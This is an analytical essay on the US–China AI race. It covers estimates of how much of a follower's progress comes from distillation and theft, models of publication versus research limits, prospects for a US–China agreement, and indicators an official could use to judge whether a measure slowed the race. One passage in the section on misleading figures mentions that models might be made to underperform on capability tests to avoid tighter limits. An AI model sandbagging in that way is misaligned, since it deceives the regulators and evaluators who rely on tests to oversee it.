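The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, which is a rough cross-check because DeepSeek and other Chinese companies release open weights. Neither estimate measures how much of the follower's progress comes from copying.

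Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, infers the share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader's work, using a second estimate by the AI Futures Project that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. A follower that was six months behind and relied on its own research would catch a halted leader in about six months. One that relied on copying would take longer, because it would have less left to copy as it got closer. If research speeds are constant, a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up imply a share of about 80%. With the same catch-up time, the share is 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. These figures are only as reliable as the two estimates behind them, and nobody has measured the share directly.

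There is direct evidence of one kind of copying, distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's answers. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese companies have since written software to automate the process. An American official said the US government believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and cited engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other reasons. Distillation can transfer selected skills to a smaller model, but it can't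 reproduce everything a leading model does.

Theft is harder to measure. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from secure against a determined state. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing confidential files about Google's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

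Researchers also carry knowledge across borders, but China depends on this less than it once did. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution.

Some research also flows the other way. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese open models and software grew while American controls tightened. American developers can read DeepSeek's paper on R1, so the one-way formula somewhat overstates what the home side loses.

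### Whether a slower home frontier slows China

Many people in the industry and in government believe that slowing down at home would give China the lead. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants a slower pace, thinks the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits what democracies can do. The objection is stronger against sharing than against slowing down. The US government has threatened sanctions against companies that covertly copy American models on an industrial scale, and a publication rule would give those companies the underlying methods for free.

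The AI Futures Project argues that slowing at home would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. It adds that China might adopt similar rules for its own safety, and that the United States could speed up again if it were about to lose its lead.

This argument applies only partly to sharing. Publication and limits on research both leave foreign developers with less to copy, but publication also makes copying easier. The table uses Gan's constant-speed equations with a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up, where copying closes about 13% of the gap each month. It assumes that either policy halves the home side's speed and, only as an illustration, that publication doubles the rate of copying. Foreign progress is measured in months of work at the leader's original speed.

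| Time since the policy began | Foreign progress, no policy | Foreign progress, limits on research | Foreign progress, publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| 12 months | 12 | 9.0 | 10.7 |
| 24 months | 24 | 15.6 | 16.9 |

Publication speeds up the foreign developer at first, while it works through research that used to be secret. After a year the developer has slowed down, but by less than half as much as under limits on research. In the long run both policies slow it to the home side's speed, but publication leaves the home side with a lasting disadvantage, a smaller lead than under limits. After two years, the lead has shrunk from 6 months of progress to 2.4 under limits and 1.1 under publication, so with publication the home side would have much less time to pause before being overtaken.

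How much publication helps foreign developers also depends on how much they would have copied anyway. A rule that lets a rival obtain 50% of home research lowers the home side's chance of winning from 50% to 40% if nothing leaks at present, but only from 42% to 40% if the rival already obtains 40% of it. Publication should therefore be less of a concern for someone who believes that China already takes most American research than for someone who credits China's progress to its own engineers. Someone with the second view should also doubt that slowing down at home would slow China much.

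A foreign rival also limits how far home developers can slow down. In Gan's earlier model, which had no foreign rival, full publication slowed them to a research share of 0.06%. If a rival races at full speed, home developers at that share lose their lead after about 13.6 months. The safest constant share that keeps the lead is 2.5%, which leaves a global risk of 57%, compared with 80% if both countries race. More than half of the remaining risk comes from the foreign developer. In practice, home developers would probably speed up again as the rival approached, because the second contest would still reward them for it.

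A rule can lower risk at home while raising it worldwide. With a cap on monthly risk in the model, the risk from the leader's own research falls from 75% to 65%, but the global risk rises from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, which lets the rival catch up at that stage.

### Limiting what leaks abroad

The government could limit sharing to licensed home developers. Even with perfect security, this would leave the home group with the 57% chance in the first table, because its members would still ease off. It would also exclude home start-ups and independent researchers. Perfect security is unlikely, because every member would hold everyone's secrets. Suppose three developers each face a 10% chance that spies steal everything they hold. Without sharing, the expected loss is 10% of their combined research. If they share everything, a single theft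 exposes all of it, and the chance of at least one theft is 27%.

Members could share findings with one another immediately and publish them six months later. If China is four to eight months behind, many of the findings would come out about when Chinese developers reached the same stage. The drawback is that outsiders would have to wait six months to check the work for errors or dangers. Applying the delay to home developers as well would be a mistake, because a six-month head start multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.6 in Gan's model, which would restore much of the contest at home.

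Security duties could slow copying directly. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the time a rival needs to catch a halted leader from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the rival's research capacity, as chip controls might, lengthens it to only 13.3. But guarding files doesn't stop distillation, which requires only a model's answers. To prevent distillation, companies would have to screen customers and restrict what they can ask, which would cost the companies sales and inconvenience legitimate users. Strict secrecy within laboratories would also make it harder for researchers at different companies to use one another's work, which a sharing rule is meant to enable.

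Sharing with allies would ease competition among more developers if allied governments imposed the same duty on their own industries. Each government would lose some control over who sees its industry's research and depend on the others to enforce the rule. If the sharing group in the earlier example grew from three developers to five, the chance of at least one break-in would rise from 27% to 41%.

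### Sharing with China

Only a deal that included China would weaken the second contest as well. If a fraction φ of home research reaches the foreign side and a fraction ψ comes back, the formula for two equal sides at r = 1 becomes

x = (1 − φψ) / (2 + φ + ψ)²

and the home side wins with probability (1 + ψ)/(2 + φ + ψ). With φ at 0.5, this gives:

| Foreign research that comes back (ψ) | Spending by each side | Home side's chance of winning | Home side's payoff |
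|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 40% | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.116 | 45% | 0.339 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 50% | 0.417 |

Without sharing, the home side's payoff is 0.25. It would do better by sharing, even with a rival that returned only half as much as it received. But each side would still gain by withholding, as home developers do, and no court could order a foreign state to publish. The home side would also give up its lead, though the AI Futures Project points out that openness would make it easier to check that both sides were keeping their promises.

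*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes a smaller exchange, in which the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal systems have become. This would build trust and prepare for inspections, but it wouldn't make a lead less valuable because it wouldn't transfer any methods. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that in a very decisive race without an agreement, learning that the rival is close could make both sides more reckless.

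Leakage now could make a later agreement harder to keep. Gan models a pause that either country can secretly break. Inspections must be frequent enough to deter cheating and cheap enough that both countries will pay for them. In Gan's example, both conditions hold only while a cheating follower would need at least 6.9 months to catch up. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, which cuts the catch-up time from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years, so the agreement can last 18.9 months. If the countries start level and a 12-month lead would be decisive, it can last only 12.4 months. The payoffs and inspection costs are assumptions, so these figures are not forecasts.

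In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, a joint pause can be easier when the two states are level. The results differ because these states choose once and can't break a promise later. Leakage that brings rivals closer could therefore help them agree on a pause but make it harder to maintain. Gan finds that a verified promise by both countries to do the same safety research would extend the agreement from 18.9 months to 25.5, because it makes cooperation more valuable.

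In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. That November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But Trump told an Asia-Pacific summit the same week that the United States would not allow any global regulation to control or stifle AI, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. Xi has promoted open-source AI and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS countries, which is a much weaker commitment than requiring every Chinese developer to publish its findings.

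## Checking whether a measure has slowed the race

After a government adopts a measure, an official will have to decide whether to keep, tighten or withdraw it. The official has to check not only whether research spending fell but also whether the measure changed the feature of the race it was meant to change, because a chip shortage can also reduce spending.

### What to watch

| What the measure may change | Sign to watch |
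|---|---|
| Decisiveness | Does a lead of a given length still win the same share of new customers and revenue? |
| Gap between winning and losing | Do developers that fall behind keep more of their income and funding? |
| Relative strength | Are laggards using more compute for research? |
| Cost of effort | Has compute become more expensive, and are all developers using less? |
| Number of contestants | Are new firms training frontier models? |
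| Spillover | How soon can rivals reproduce a new finding? |
| Private spending on compute | Have developers cut their own purchases by as much as the government supplies? |

Market share alone isn't enough to measure decisiveness. Suppose two developers compete for new business customers, and a three-month lead brings the leader 60% of them. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so by Gan's formula κ is ln(1.5)/3, or 0.135 per month. After the measure, the leader wins only 55%. If its lead is still three months, κ has halved to 0.067. But if the lead has shrunk to a month and a half, κ is still about 0.134, and the leader's share has fallen only because its rival is closer behind.

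For public compute, the official needs to know what developers had planned to buy, because free allowances may simply replace private purchases.

### How often the lead changes hands

Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Another 17 models had taken the lead by June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and none had led for more than 98 days.

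Many of these changes were between models from the same company, so they are little help in judging the contest. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI led from August 2025 to June 2026 except for 23 days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Small leads are also unreliable. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. Epoch AI's re-estimated scores put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 161.3 to 161.0, and the margin of error on each score spans more than 11 points.

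The overall lead may not be the one that customers care about. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall in September 2026, 166 to 164, but trailed it on software engineering, 164 to 167. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and do office work. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second, while OpenAI held the overall lead for most of that time. An official who compared total revenue with the overall index would conclude that a lead was worth very little. A better method is to compare the revenue from each product with the lead in that area.

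How far laggards trail the leaders is a useful baseline for levelling. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The four-month gap between open-weight and closed models is another baseline.

### How developers use their compute

The figures for OpenAI below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and those for Anthropic from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The shares for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai are calculated from spending figures that Epoch AI took from their stock-market filings.

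| Developer and period | Research, training and internal use | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At least 52% | At most 44% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 66% | At most 27% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 79% | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 95% | 5% |

The rest of Anthropic's compute goes to free access to Claude. These shares include safety research, so they aren't directly comparable with Gan's. But halving κ in Gan's model cuts capability research from 50% of compute to 8%, and a measure that effective would be obvious even in figures this rough.

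Smaller changes are harder to detect. Epoch AI estimates how much compute each leading developer was using at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents:

| Developer | Best estimate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
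| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

If Meta increased its compute by half, the new total would still fall within the range estimated for the old one. A change may be easier to estimate than a level, since the earlier and later estimates share the same assumptions, but an official shouldn't act on a 50% rise that appears only in outside estimates. Nor can these estimates show whether public compute displaces private purchases. Even an EU gigafactory equivalent to 250,000 H100s would be smaller than the uncertainty about OpenAI's compute alone, so the official would need developers' purchase records.

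### Why capital spending reacts slowly

Capital spending is easier to follow because large listed companies report it every quarter. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts four companies' planned spending for 2026 at $720–740 billion: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

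These totals cover much more than the frontier race. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute, and the top five developers together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI.

Capital spending is also slow to respond to a measure. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic links its 2026 revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. Anthropic has since signed deals for roughly $800 billion of additional capacity, and it can't cancel most of them unless a supplier fails to deliver. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, the race could be almost over before a measure affected capital spending. The split of compute between research and customers can change much sooner, because Anthropic runs all its compute as one shared resource.

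### How the figures can mislead

The official should compare developers' spending with what they would have spent without the measure, rather than with what they spent before it. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* finds that compute spending is tripling every year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic. If a measure halved what OpenAI would otherwise have spent, its spending would still be 50% higher after a year. Before the measure starts, the official should publish a forecast of spending without it, along with the results that would lead to tightening or withdrawing the measure.

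Spending can also fall below the forecast for reasons unrelated to policy. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, according to Fitzgerald. Companies may also run short of money. In August 2026, Epoch AI judged in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that funding was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. But in late October, Alphabet's shares fell by a record amount as investors questioned the return on AI spending, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth*.

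Chip rental prices can help separate these causes. A chip shortage raises prices, while a policy that makes developers want less compute lowers them. A funding shortage also lowers them, so the official should check whether developers are finding it harder to borrow or sell shares.

A shift of compute from research to customers can also be misleading. Developers may make that shift simply because customers are paying more. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for the text AI models process and produce seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

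Research can also continue in forms that nobody measures. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, yet its spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Final training runs were a small share of research compute at all three companies that Epoch AI studied, so a regulator that monitored only these runs would miss most of that compute.

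Staff numbers are also becoming less informative. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month. The amount of agent work that the world's chips could do grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A developer could therefore do much more research with the same staff and research compute.

Capability tests become less useful as models improve. Two models that score 97% and 98% look almost level, although one may be far better at tasks the test doesn't include. Leads could then appear to shrink even though no laggard had caught up. Developers might also make models underperform on tests to avoid tighter limits. The AI Futures Project suggests using some private tests, and giving models extra training on AI research tasks to reveal hidden abilities.

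### Finding a fair comparison

If a measure applies to every American developer, there is no similar unaffected group to compare them with. Chinese developers are a poor substitute because they learn from American work, so they would slow down too. In the earlier example of limits that halve the home side's speed, home developers make six months of progress in a year and the foreign developer makes nine. Comparing the two suggests a slowdown of three months, but the limits actually slowed the home side by six.

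Applying the measure to one developer first causes a similar problem, because its rivals react. In Gan's model, the rivals also cut their research, so comparing the developer with them would understate the measure's effect.

A government could instead introduce the measure in one product area at a time, for example by requiring developers to publish findings on software engineering first and on mathematics a year later. Epoch AI already scores these areas separately. If progress during that year slowed from 16 points a year to 10 in software engineering and from 16 to 14 in mathematics, causes common to both areas would explain two points of the slowdown in software, and the measure would explain the other four. Four points would be an overestimate if developers had moved researchers from software to mathematics to avoid publishing.

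Phasing works better for rules that help customers switch, because a government could apply them to coding tools before consumer chatbots and compare how much a lead earns in each market. Williams used similar differences in timing to study Celera's genes.

### What developers would have to disclose

Anthropic discloses more in its filing than other developers do in their accounts, but not how it divides compute between training, research and customers. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, and much of what outsiders know about its spending comes from press reports. Google and Meta don't make clear how much of their compute goes to their frontier laboratories. Outsiders also can't see how capable unreleased models are or how many customers switch after each release.

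In August 2026 the Institute for Progress called on AI developers to publish how much compute they use for each stage of training, for other research and for customers. It also asked them to report how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI rather than by people, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. American law requires almost none of this, and the think tank advises against making it compulsory, so a developer could stop reporting when the figures became awkward. The think tank also wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, to place staff inside the companies, which would make officials less dependent on what developers choose to publish.

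The auditors in the AI Futures Project's proposal would supply figures on compute use, and outside evaluators would test internal models. These checks could begin before any limits applied, to provide a baseline for judging the limits later.

Both proposals would improve the figures on research effort, but neither covers sales data. To measure decisiveness, the official would need each developer's monthly revenue by product and the number of customers it gained and lost.

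### A worked decision

Suppose that a year after a measure began, audited figures show that the leader's research compute is as forecast, the laggard's is 50% above forecast, and leads have become shorter. The compute figures suggest that leads have shortened because of levelling rather than because the race has become less decisive.

In the two-contestant Tullock model, the weaker side's average effort is ω times the stronger side's at every r. Lowering r therefore changes both sides' effort by the same percentage, so it can't be the reason only the laggard's rose. If the laggard was expected to use 60% as much research compute as the leader, it now uses 90% as much, so ω has risen from 0.6 to 0.9. The table compares the audited figures with what each change would do on its own, starting from r = 1.

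| | Leader's research compute | Laggard's research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Audited figures | No change | +50% |
| ω rises from 0.6 to 0.9 | +6% | +60% |
| r falls from 1 to 0.5 | −48% | −48% |
| Both sides share half their research | −67% | −67% |

Levelling comes closest by far. A drop in r from 1 to about 0.94 would explain the remaining difference, but so would a slightly smaller prize. Leads are shorter because the laggard does more research.

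Total research compute is 19% above the forecast, so the measure has sped up the race. The official shouldn't tighten it, because further levelling would raise the total again. Withdrawing it would remove the cause, although the laggard would keep any chips it had already bought. If the government wants to keep the measure for the sake of competition, bringing the total back to the forecast would take another policy that lowered r to about 0.79.

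The official should check the sales data before choosing. If a lead of a given length now wins a much smaller share of new customers, decisiveness has fallen after all, and a larger prize has probably kept the leader spending. The official should then keep whatever lowered decisiveness and tax the winner's profits to reduce the prize.
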